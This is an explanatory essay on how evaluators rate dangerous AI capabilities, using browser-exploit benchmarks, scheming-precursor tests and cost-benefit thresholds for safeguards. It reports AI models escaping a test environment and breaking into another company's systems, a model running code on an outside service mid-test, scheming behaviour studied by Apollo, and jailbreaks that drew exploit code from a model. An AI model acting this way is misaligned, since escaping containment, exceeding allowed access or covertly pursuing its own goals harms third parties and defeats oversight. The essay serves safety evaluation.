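# Conservative proxies versus demonstrated harm in rating dangerous AI capabilities

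## What a capability rating decides and what can count as evidence

A developer tests a new AI model on a web browser. The model finds a flaw and crashes the browser but has not taken control of it. Someone has to decide today which safeguards apply to the model.

The decision depends on a dangerous-capability rating, a judgement of how much serious harm a model could do, or help people do, in a field such as biology or cyberattack. Evaluators can rarely test the harm itself, so they test something earlier or easier and must work out what success on it means. In the browser case, they can treat the crash as enough warning to apply strong safeguards now, or they can wait until the model has carried out the whole attack. Waiting risks a false negative, in which they rate a dangerous model as not dangerous. Acting on the crash risks the opposite error, a false positive.

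OpenAI faced almost this case in 2026. Its model GPT-5.5 could use one memory flaw in widely used software only to cause a crash. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned the same flaw into an exploit primitive, a building block that gives an attacker some controlled effect, such as reading memory that should be off limits. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the new models in July, Sol still did not build a complete working attack on any of the real software in that test. OpenAI gave both models the same cyber rating.

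### What the rating sets off

A rating compares a model with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyberattack, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

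Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter conversations, restrict some abilities to vetted users, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A rating can also delay the developer's own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of a later model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

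The developer normally sets the rating, and others supply part of the evidence. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used evidence from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, and Irregular, a security company. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model before release. OpenAI gave both of them a version that refused less often, so that they would not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Governments can also affect a release directly. When OpenAI showed the GPT-5.6 models to the US government, officials asked it to start with a preview limited to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied that preview.

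*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular person or group and a particular harm, so an impressive skill is not dangerous by itself. A novice may lack knowledge, materials and a laboratory, and a model can supply only the knowledge. A state laboratory already has the materials, so the same advice may help it much more. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. A rating is hard to interpret unless it specifies who is using the model and what they could do without it.

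### What a stand-in can prove

A proxy is a test task that stands in for a harmful task that evaluators cannot or should not test directly. A precursor is a capability that evaluators expect to see on the way to a more dangerous one. For example, being able to crash a program comes before being able to take control of it. Precursors often serve as proxies, but not every proxy is a precursor. A virology quiz can stand in for hands-on laboratory skill, even though answering quiz questions is not a stage in making a virus.

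*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains why developers rely on proxies for demonstrated harm. It concerns harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and developers cannot wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. Developers have to start preparing before there is clear evidence of the capability. Testers therefore try to misuse the model themselves, stopping short of real damage, to see how far they get.

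How much a failed attempt proves depends on several assumptions, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) spells out. Testers first list the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry out any of those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after further training on them, and that training must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it after release, and the testers must be roughly as inventive as the attackers they imitate. The paper describes this last condition as hard to justify, because no team will think of every strategy or build the best possible software around the model.

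Much of that list concerns elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, training or computing budget. If elicitation is poor, a failed test may reflect those efforts more than the model's limits.

Suppose that nobody can do harm H without being able to do task P. Then a model that cannot do P cannot do H, but a model that can do P may or may not be able to do H. Proxies like P are therefore useful for ruling out, which means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached a threshold, but only while models keep failing them. Once a model passes, evaluators need a harder test or a policy for acting without one.

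### The kinds of evidence, from cheapest to most complete

Knowledge questions take the fewest resources to run, but two sets that OpenAI uses to test troubleshooting give opposite results when comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with experts. One has 350 questions about virology experiments that went wrong, and a model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Sol scored 55.5%, while 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. The other set asks for a written fix to a faulty laboratory protocol. Sol scored 43.5%, below the 54% benchmark that OpenAI set from the results of 19 scientists.

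In single-step tests, the model carries out a task instead of answering questions. The tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* are small and have one objective each, such as working out how an unfamiliar program functions or avoiding detection by a security tool. Sol solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. The browser crash is also a single step, and some benchmarks, including Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), score causing a crash and gaining control as separate steps.

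Chained steps are harder because errors accumulate. Irregular's longer scenarios require the model to carry an attack from start to finish. Sol solved 7 of 11 at least once, but its average success rate was 28%. The UK AI Security Institute runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Sol in 7 of 10. If every step were equally hard and allowed no second try, those results would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 99% per step. These estimates are rough, because real agents do retry and ten attempts is a small sample. Still, they suggest that a gain that would hardly show in a test of single steps can move a model from usually failing the full attack to usually completing it.

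Trials with human participants measure uplift directly by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. CSIS describes two such trials in biology with different results. In one, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the model group did.) In the other, 153 participants did the work in a laboratory, and access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages. These results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, but they show how much a rating can depend on which task the trial measures.

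An end-to-end demonstration is evidence that the model completed every step of the harmful task, or a faithful safe version of it, under realistic conditions. The network simulation falls short of that standard because the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defence. OpenAI's later model Astra came closer in expert-led tests, which used real software and defences and lacked only a victim. OpenAI found that Astra could build an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer once a well-defended browser opened a file.

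The most complete evidence of a dangerous capability is a real incident, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. After such an incident, nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic, but the evidence is available only once harm has occurred.

### Why the most complete evidence is often out of reach

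In biology, law and ethics limit what evaluators can test. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the national laws behind it forbid making biological weapons, and an experiment that succeeded in making a pandemic virus would create the danger evaluators wanted to measure. They have to stop at a written plan or at practice on harmless material, then estimate how much difficulty remains. That estimate matters a good deal because the two human trials had such different results.

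Cyber tests come closer to real conditions because a copy of a browser behaves like the browser. A hospital network is harder to copy, since it includes staff, defenders and forgotten old machines, and attacking the real one would endanger patients. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as classified networks or real crises, and that after recent containment failures testers should not try. Even ordinary tests can affect systems outside the test. OpenAI reported that while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Sol on a task with no solution, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

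Evaluators also have limited time and computing budgets. SecureBio had about a week in April 2026 to examine two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and the version that OpenAI released differed slightly from both. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. A failure therefore shows only what the model could not do within the budget, and an attacker with more money or patience might get further.

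An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from thousands of past fires, but there is no record of engineered pandemics that would show how often a model with a given test score leads to one. For harms this large, waiting for the complete event before acting means acting too late to prevent it.

### Believing and treating

Evaluators' beliefs about a model are distinct from their decisions about how to treat it, but official wording often makes the two easy to confuse. In its July report, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" Sol as High in cybersecurity, which describes a decision. In the next sentence, it extended the label to two smaller models because they "do reach our High threshold", which is a factual claim.

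An evaluator might think there is a one-in-five chance that a model has reached a threshold, and more testing could raise or lower that estimate. Decisions about how to treat the model allow fewer gradations, since the filter is either on or off and the model is released either to everyone or to a few. Two evaluators who agree on the one-in-five estimate can still disagree about using the filter because one is more worried about missing a danger. Evaluators can also agree about the filter while holding quite different beliefs about whether the model has reached the threshold. Arguments about ratings get stuck when one side is disputing the evidence and the other is disputing the stakes.

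A conservative rating treats a model as if it had reached a threshold, although nobody has shown that it has. The rating determines how the model is handled without establishing whether it has reached the threshold. This works as a safety margin. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) expect more precise measurement of AI risks to reduce the need for large margins.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows that a developer can take precautions against a capability before it concludes that a model has it. The company announced that it could not currently rule out that Astra had reached Critical, which meant that it lacked evidence to exclude that level, a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was still pausing work. It also tightened security and planned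 further tests with government agencies and AI safety groups, according to ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI did not say it believed that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, when some of the precautions were already weeks old.

A developer can take extra precautions without doubting that a model falls below a threshold. OpenAI stated outright that Sol did not cross Critical, since the model had found flaws and exploit primitives in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but no complete attack. But no benchmark covers every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and OpenAI cited this remaining uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

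Keeping the two questions apart also prevents people from treating a precaution as evidence. Suppose a company rates a model High to be safe, then later argues that a new model must be High because it scores about as well as the old one. If nobody has tested the old model further, the second rating rests on no more evidence than the first.

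## Checking whether a precursor predicts the harm

Evaluators can learn about an attack from a browser crash only if they know how the two are related. A model's failure on a test supports a rating of "not dangerous" only if the harm requires the ability being tested. A pass supports a rating of "dangerous" if the remaining steps are easy, or if an attacker could get them done some other way. Many tests meet only one of these conditions.

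A proxy test can be much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass the test. Failing would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.4%, while passing would raise it only to about 18%. If only 5% of harmless models passed, a pass would raise the chance to about 69%.

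Whether the remaining steps are easy depends on who is using the model. If a model finds a way to crash a program, an experienced exploit developer may be able to finish the attack alone, but a novice would be stuck. The missing steps can also come from a second model or from published code. Passing the precursor test can therefore justify strong safeguards against skilled attackers while providing very little evidence about what an amateur could do.

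It is hard to prove that a precursor is necessary for a harm, because the claim covers every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of. For example, a model could make progress toward an attack on a browser without ever passing a crash test, even though crashing a program looks like an unavoidable stage in taking control of it. Lee and Brumley, who built ExploitBench, report that one family of browser bugs rarely causes crashes. These bugs are in the compiler that translates web code into machine code as it runs. They make the compiler produce wrong code, and automated crash checks miss the error.

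### What evaluators have to assume

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before a clean test result can count as evidence of safety. For a model that already exists, its three assumptions are much the same as those of Clymer and colleagues. The tests must cover every route to harm, any model that could cause the harm must also be able to do the proxy tasks, and the testers must elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly.

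The last of these can fail badly. The companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an older example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. The 5% score reflected the limits of the earlier software, so it would have been a mistake to treat it as the model's limit.

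Forecasting what future models will do takes seven assumptions. Three repeat the ones above, applied to precursors and to models that nobody has built yet. The other four are new:

- The precursor really is a prerequisite for the dangerous capability.
- The gap between them, measured in the computing power used for training, is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
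- Their forecasts from those inputs are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might eventually justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, and they can give themselves an advantage by testing a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might use a method that no human would consider. They think tracking the inputs is feasible, but accurate forecasting would need a track record, and in 2024 they found none.

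They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. An inadequate defence would then halt development even if no test had found a dangerous capability. This remedy goes much further than the list requires, and someone who rejects it can still use the list to ask which assumption would have to be false for a particular rating to be wrong.

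### How a precursor can fail to warn

Developers use precursor tests so that, when a model passes one, they have time to strengthen their safeguards before the dangerous capability arrives. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways this can go wrong.

The gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the interval between tests. Suppose the capability appears ten weeks after its precursor and a developer tests every thirteen weeks. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, there is a 23% chance that no test falls within those ten weeks. If the developer also needs six weeks to build safeguards, a test has to fall in the first four weeks to give enough warning, and the chance of that is 31%.

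A gap of ten weeks is realistic for cyberattack. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported Sol's exploit primitives, and by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra could build a complete attack. These are announcement dates, so the real gap between the capabilities may have been shorter or longer.

The precursor and the dangerous capability may also appear together because they share a cause. If a new training method improves a model's long chains of reasoning, the model could learn to crash programs and to take control of them in the same training run. Frequent testing doesn't help much in this case, because there is no model with only one of the two abilities to test. Better elicitation can also bring out both abilities at once in a model that developers have already released.

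In the remaining case, the danger appears without the precursor, because the precursor was never necessary for it. This is the worst of the three cases for a developer who relies on the test, because each negative result seems reassuring and no later result will reveal the mistake.

### From crash to control in ExploitBench

ExploitBench makes it possible to measure how often an early stage of an attack led to a later one. It targets V8, the engine that runs the code in web pages for Chrome, Edge and other browsers built on the same base. Lee and Brumley chose 41 V8 bugs that had already been fixed. They gave each model the vulnerable version, a short description of the bug, and the fix, and they left V8's normal defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs.

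The benchmark divides an attack into 16 flags, each a small achievement that a program can check, and groups them into five tiers. Nine models each had three runs at every bug, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one reasoning step and one tool use. A model got credit for any flag it reached in at least one run. The grading programs used new random values each round, which caused 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses to fail.

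Eight of the models were publicly available. Anthropic had not released the ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The table shows how far the models got with the standard setup. The last column adds up the results for the eight public models, so each of the 41 bugs counts eight times.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview (of 41 bugs) | Eight public models (of 328 model-bug pairs) |
|---|---:|---:|
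| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 322 |
| Triggered the bug, for example with a crash | 37 | 135 |
| Built primitives inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory | 35 | 54 |
| Built general primitives, which work outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Ran code of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview reached full control on 18 of the 37 bugs it triggered, or 49%. It reached general primitives on 21 bugs and full control on 18 of those, or 86%. The public models triggered a bug in 135 cases and never reached full control. These percentages are valid only if a model that reached a late stage on a bug had also reached the earlier ones, which is how Lee and Brumley describe the ladder.

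For Mythos Preview, the hardest step was escaping the sandbox. It escaped on 21 (60%) of the 35 bugs where it had primitives inside the sandbox. Lee and Brumley describe this step as nearly certain for the model, but they count only the 21 bugs on which it succeeded. The public models escaped in 2 of 54 cases, both by GPT-5.5.

Zero successes out of 135 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the cases were independent, a true success rate of up to about 2% would be consistent with the result at the usual 95% level. But they aren't independent, because the models faced the same bugs and some of the models came from the same company. For GPT-5.5 alone, which had no successes from 27 triggered bugs, the upper limit is about 11%. When Lee and Brumley instead ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software, it triggered 31 bugs and reached full control on one.

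Across all nine models in the study, about one triggered bug in ten led to full control, but the rate was about half for one model and close to zero for the rest. Using that one model's rate to judge any of the others, or the reverse, would have been badly misleading.

General primitives predicted full control much better than crashes did, but they came much later. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview had its first primitives inside the sandbox within roughly 40 turns and full control between turns 110 and 200. Once a model can do the last steps, it may go from precursor to complete exploit within a single run. Evaluators who wait for a precursor that reliably predicts the harm may get almost no warning.

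Experts can also misjudge how hard the remaining steps are. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same bug had discussed but dismissed as too complex to work reliably. People often make a similar judgement when they claim that a crash is still a long way from an attack.

Even the highest level on this scale falls short of real harm. The models did not have to find the bugs, and running code in V8 is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab, according to Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. An attacker would also need an exploit that works across different versions and evades security software. Lee and Brumley test neither and warn against reading their scores as success rates in real attacks.

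### Present danger and early warning

In May 2026, a crash caused by a public model was weak evidence that the model could take control of a browser, but stronger evidence that some later model would. Evaluators can use a precursor like this to judge present danger or to give early warning, and each use needs its own evidence. To judge present danger, they need to know how often this model, or a very similar one, gets from the precursor to the harm. Early warning requires an estimate of how long it will be before later models can do so.

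The best evidence for an early warning in May came from Mythos Preview. It had the same bugs, tools and turn limit as the public models, so its success showed that a current model could complete the later steps. Lee and Brumley call the gap between it and the public models a "forward indicator" of what public models would reach. Without that comparison, the public models' 135 triggered bugs and no completed attacks could have meant that the next stage was years away.

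The gap closed quickly. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Five weeks later, OpenAI began Sol's limited preview and described the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score for Astra, compared with 78.5% for Sol. (OpenAI based its Critical rating of Astra on expert-led tests as well.)

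According to the research group Epoch AI, the score on the public ExploitBench leaderboard is the average share of the 16 flags that a model reaches. A model can reach many flags without finishing a single attack, so a score of 78.5% does not mean full control on 78.5% of the bugs. A score of 100%, however, would mean full control on every bug.

OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen old bugs in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. Astra's drop from 100% on the old test does not measure how much it had memorised, because the new test counts attacks that succeed in running code, which some of the bugs may not allow. The new test still separates the two models much more clearly than the old one did, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws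 during it.

A turn limit that was adequate for one generation of models can understate what the next can do. In May, Lee and Brumley argued that the public models were not failing for lack of turns, because their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. That was a reasonable reading for those models, but the new test gives a reason to revisit it. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to the limit and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits.

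The type of bug was also a good guide to how far an attack would get, but only among the eight public models. They did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and built no primitives from the compiler bugs. Mythos Preview reached full control on both types, so a rule such as "compiler bugs are safe for now", based on the public models, would have been wrong for it.

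A precursor also loses its value once every model passes it. All nine models ran the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, so that stage could not distinguish weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI found the same problem with whole benchmarks in June 2026. On several older cyber tests, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits.

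Evaluators have to remeasure how often a triggered bug leads to a completed attack for each new generation of models, using fresh tasks and a budget that the model does not exhaust. They need to count both bugs triggered and attacks completed, because a rise in completed attacks could mean that the model triggers more bugs or that it gets further with each one. Only the second changes how well a crash predicts a completed attack.

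### When a precursor is a guess about skills

The stages in ExploitBench are parts of one task, and the model uses what it produces at one stage in the next. Many precursors are less directly connected to the harm. Evaluators test for a skill because they think a dangerous behaviour would require it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked precursors of this kind in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025).

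Scheming means that a model covertly pursues its own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests for two skills it considered necessary for scheming. One was reasoning about oneself. In an example task, a filter blocks a word the model has to write, and the model must notice this and change the filter. The other was keeping track of what someone else knows. In an example of this, the model orders supplies for a party where a couple will learn their baby's sex, and it must keep the user from learning the sex beforehand.

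In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. The tests give a model a goal that conflicts with what its developers want and check whether it resorts to deception or sabotage. Apollo later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty. The easy versions included strong hints, and the hard ones included few or none.

Scores on the precursor tests correlated strongly with general ability (0.816). The correlation for the scheming tests was 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that general ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor tests seem to have measured mostly general ability, which was a weak guide to a model's scheming score.

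Apollo then looked for precursor thresholds that could reliably warn of scheming. It tried a grid of thresholds, ten for the precursors and ten for scheming at each level of difficulty, and looked for pairs where no model exceeded the scheming threshold while staying below the precursor one. Some pairs missed few models, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold so high that it was hard to exceed. When the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, many pairs missed models. Apollo judged the miss rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

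Apollo also tried to predict the scheming scores directly from the precursor scores, but the fit was poor. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were useless or misleading. Even this overstates the precursors' predictive value, because Apollo could see afterwards which versions worked best, and an evaluator in May 2024 would have had to choose without knowing that.

The hard precursor tests failed because many of them depended on one unusual insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's own output. Very capable models often never checked for this and scored zero. An early warning requires precursor scores to stay ahead of scheming scores, and on the hard versions they no longer did, because making the precursor harder had made it less necessary for scheming. Barnett and Thiergart warn about this case, in which the danger arrives without the precursor.

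The study does not show that all precursors predict scheming poorly. It covers one small set of tests, and Apollo calls it a research note, less rigorous than its published papers. The scheming tests also measure both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to do so. A model that could scheme but didn't would get a low score, and no test of skill could predict that. The precursors may therefore predict poorly partly because of how the scheming tests are designed. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the precursors as an early warning, since they have to predict results on the tests that evaluators actually use.

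Apollo Research advises evaluators to try building a direct test of the dangerous capability before they settle for measuring a precursor. A direct test is often feasible for attacks on browsers but much less so for engineered pandemics.

### Validating a proxy on safe tasks

If evaluators can't run the harmful task, they can at least check whether their proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that are safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing this with human trials. It concerns uplift, expressed as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it.

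Researchers would start by scoring each task on features such as its complexity, the expertise and materials it needs, and how easily others could detect it. They would use these scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of safe tasks, treating one task in each pair as the proxy and the other as the target. If the proxies predicted the targets well whenever the tasks were similar enough, researchers would have some reason to trust a proxy for a harmful task that is about as similar to it.

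The proposed standards for "well" are low. In the main text, the proxy must account for more than 25% of the variation in uplift on tasks that researchers did not use to fit the prediction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The correlation of 0.412 between general ability and scheming in Apollo's data would meet the appendix's minimum. Standards like these may be useful for discarding worthless proxies, but they are too weak to support a claim that a model is safe.

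Correlation is also an incomplete test, because a proxy could track uplift well across ordinary models and still miss the one model that crosses a danger threshold. Apollo's method addresses this problem more directly by counting misses at particular thresholds, and evaluators could apply it to the same safe pairs.

Vaccaro and colleagues work through an example from biosecurity in which the proxy is to design a way of making a harmless protein and the target is to plan how to acquire materials that could also serve a weapon. They assign numbers to both tasks and get a similarity of 0.78. A formula then converts the similarity into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid:

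P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × 0.78)) ≈ 0.88

The paper describes the constants 0.75 and 1.59 as assumptions chosen for illustration. They affect the result more than the similarity does. The formula gives a 68% chance that the proxy is valid when the similarity is zero, and 91% when it is one. Until researchers estimate the constants from real trials, the 88% figure provides almost no evidence about whether the proxy works.

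The example also shows that this kind of validation is most likely to fail when the tasks differ in risk. The two tasks score nearly the same on reasoning, knowledge and resources, but they differ sharply on all four features that describe risk, including how far the harm could scale and whether anyone could reverse it. Trials on safe tasks can show how much differences in knowledge or materials matter. They can show much less about differences in risk, because a task as risky as the target would not be safe to test. People may also behave differently when they have to hide what they are doing.

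Validation would have to keep up with new models, but large human trials can take months. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crosses a set threshold. The benchmarks would then serve as precursors, and ExploitBench showed that a relationship fitted to eight models can fail on the ninth. Spot checks therefore need to include models with low predicted uplift, or researchers won't find those whose uplift was underestimated.

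Little data is available so far for fitting such a prediction. The paper lists nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks. They use different tasks and scoring, four do not give a sample size, and only one has publicly available data.

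## Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

Even a well-validated proxy gives evaluators only a probability that a model is dangerous. Whether a probability of 5% or 15% justifies safeguards depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and let C be the cost of applying safeguards to a harmless model. B is the net loss that safeguards avoid when the model is dangerous, after subtracting what they cost in that case. Safeguards then have an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. They are worth applying when the benefit is larger:

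pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. If B and C are equal, it is 50%. If B is 99 times C, it is 1%, which means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each danger caught. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so evaluators need to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a pandemic, but they don't need to assign the pandemic a monetary value.

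The rule is not specific to AI. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. The paper treats wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so a kidney stays only if the chance that it belongs there is at least two thirds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for releasing AI models, weighing the harm of deploying an unsafe model against the harm of an unnecessary delay.

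### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. They run a proxy test that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 harmless ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance of danger to 95/635, or about 15%. A fail lowers it to 5/365, or about 1.4%.

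If a false alarm costs 50 units, the right decision depends on B as follows:

| B | Cut-off | After a pass (15%) | After a fail (1.4%) |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | Apply safeguards | Apply safeguards |
| 500 | 9% | Apply safeguards | Don't apply them |
| 100 | 33% | Don't apply them | Don't apply them |

If B is 5,000, it would be a mistake to skip safeguards after a model fails the test, even though the model is almost certainly harmless. Applying safeguards after a pass would also be a mistake if B is 100. Repeating the test won't settle a disagreement between someone who sets B at 5,000 and someone who sets it at 100.

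### When another test is worth running

A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. If B is 500, the 10% starting estimate is just above the cut-off, so without the test evaluators would apply safeguards and expect to lose 45 units to false alarms (90% of 50). With the test, they would expect to lose 27 units to false alarms and 2.5 to missed dangers. The test saves 15.5 units, which is the most they should spend on it. It saves nothing at the other two values of B. If C is 50, the test can change the decision only if B is between about 280 and 3,600.

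Suppose the model passes, and evaluators consider a harder test that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass. Assume its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. With B at 500, the second test would save about 31 units. With B at 100, it would save about 9, because a second pass would raise the chance of danger to 61%, enough to justify safeguards. With B at 5,000, it would still save nothing, because a fail would lower the chance only to 1.9%, and safeguards would still be justified. For the test to be useful at that value of B, about 95% of dangerous models would have to pass it.

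A test's value depends on how differently dangerous and harmless models perform on it. Kaur describes a red-team campaign, a sustained attempt to get harmful behaviour out of a model, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five independent failures would be slightly weaker evidence than that single one. Kaur therefore recommends running the procedure on a model known to have the capability, to find out how often it works. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the result.

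Higher stakes also require longer tests. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a delay. The regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful response to distinguish a harmful-response rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs 92,097.

The calculation should also include the loss from delay. If holding the model back loses 3 units a week, a test that saves 31 units is worth waiting about ten weeks for, ignoring the test's other downsides. But a developer can also release the model with strict safeguards and refine them afterwards. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with the general release of Claude Fable 5. It also offers the same model to vetted partners, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable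 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months".

Releasing a model without safeguards and testing it later makes sense only if the developer can withdraw it before much harm occurs. OpenAI avoided that gamble by delaying Astra, but the delay kept a useful model from everyone for longer.

### What belongs in B

B depends on how bad the harm would be, how many people might attempt it and how much of it the safeguards would prevent. B is larger when the harm can't be undone, as with a released pathogen or a stolen copy of the model's weights, whereas a developer can later loosen a filter that proves too strict.

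A public release reaches far more possible attackers than a release to 50 vetted companies, so a filter can be justified in the first case and not in the second, even for the same model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone running the model can leave out the developer's filters and train away its refusals. A filter on the developer's own service then adds very little to B, so the main decision is whether to publish the weights.

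Even on a closed service, filters miss some dangerous requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a purpose-built biology filter on dangerous requests disguised as legitimate research and found that it caught 92% of them. An attacker with ten independent tries would have a 57% chance of getting at least one past it, unless the developer noticed the attempts and closed the account. The share of requests that a filter blocks is therefore a poor estimate of the share of harm it prevents.

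B should also exclude harm that attackers could cause with other tools. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Ratings depend on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

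Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, barring foreign nationals from using it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

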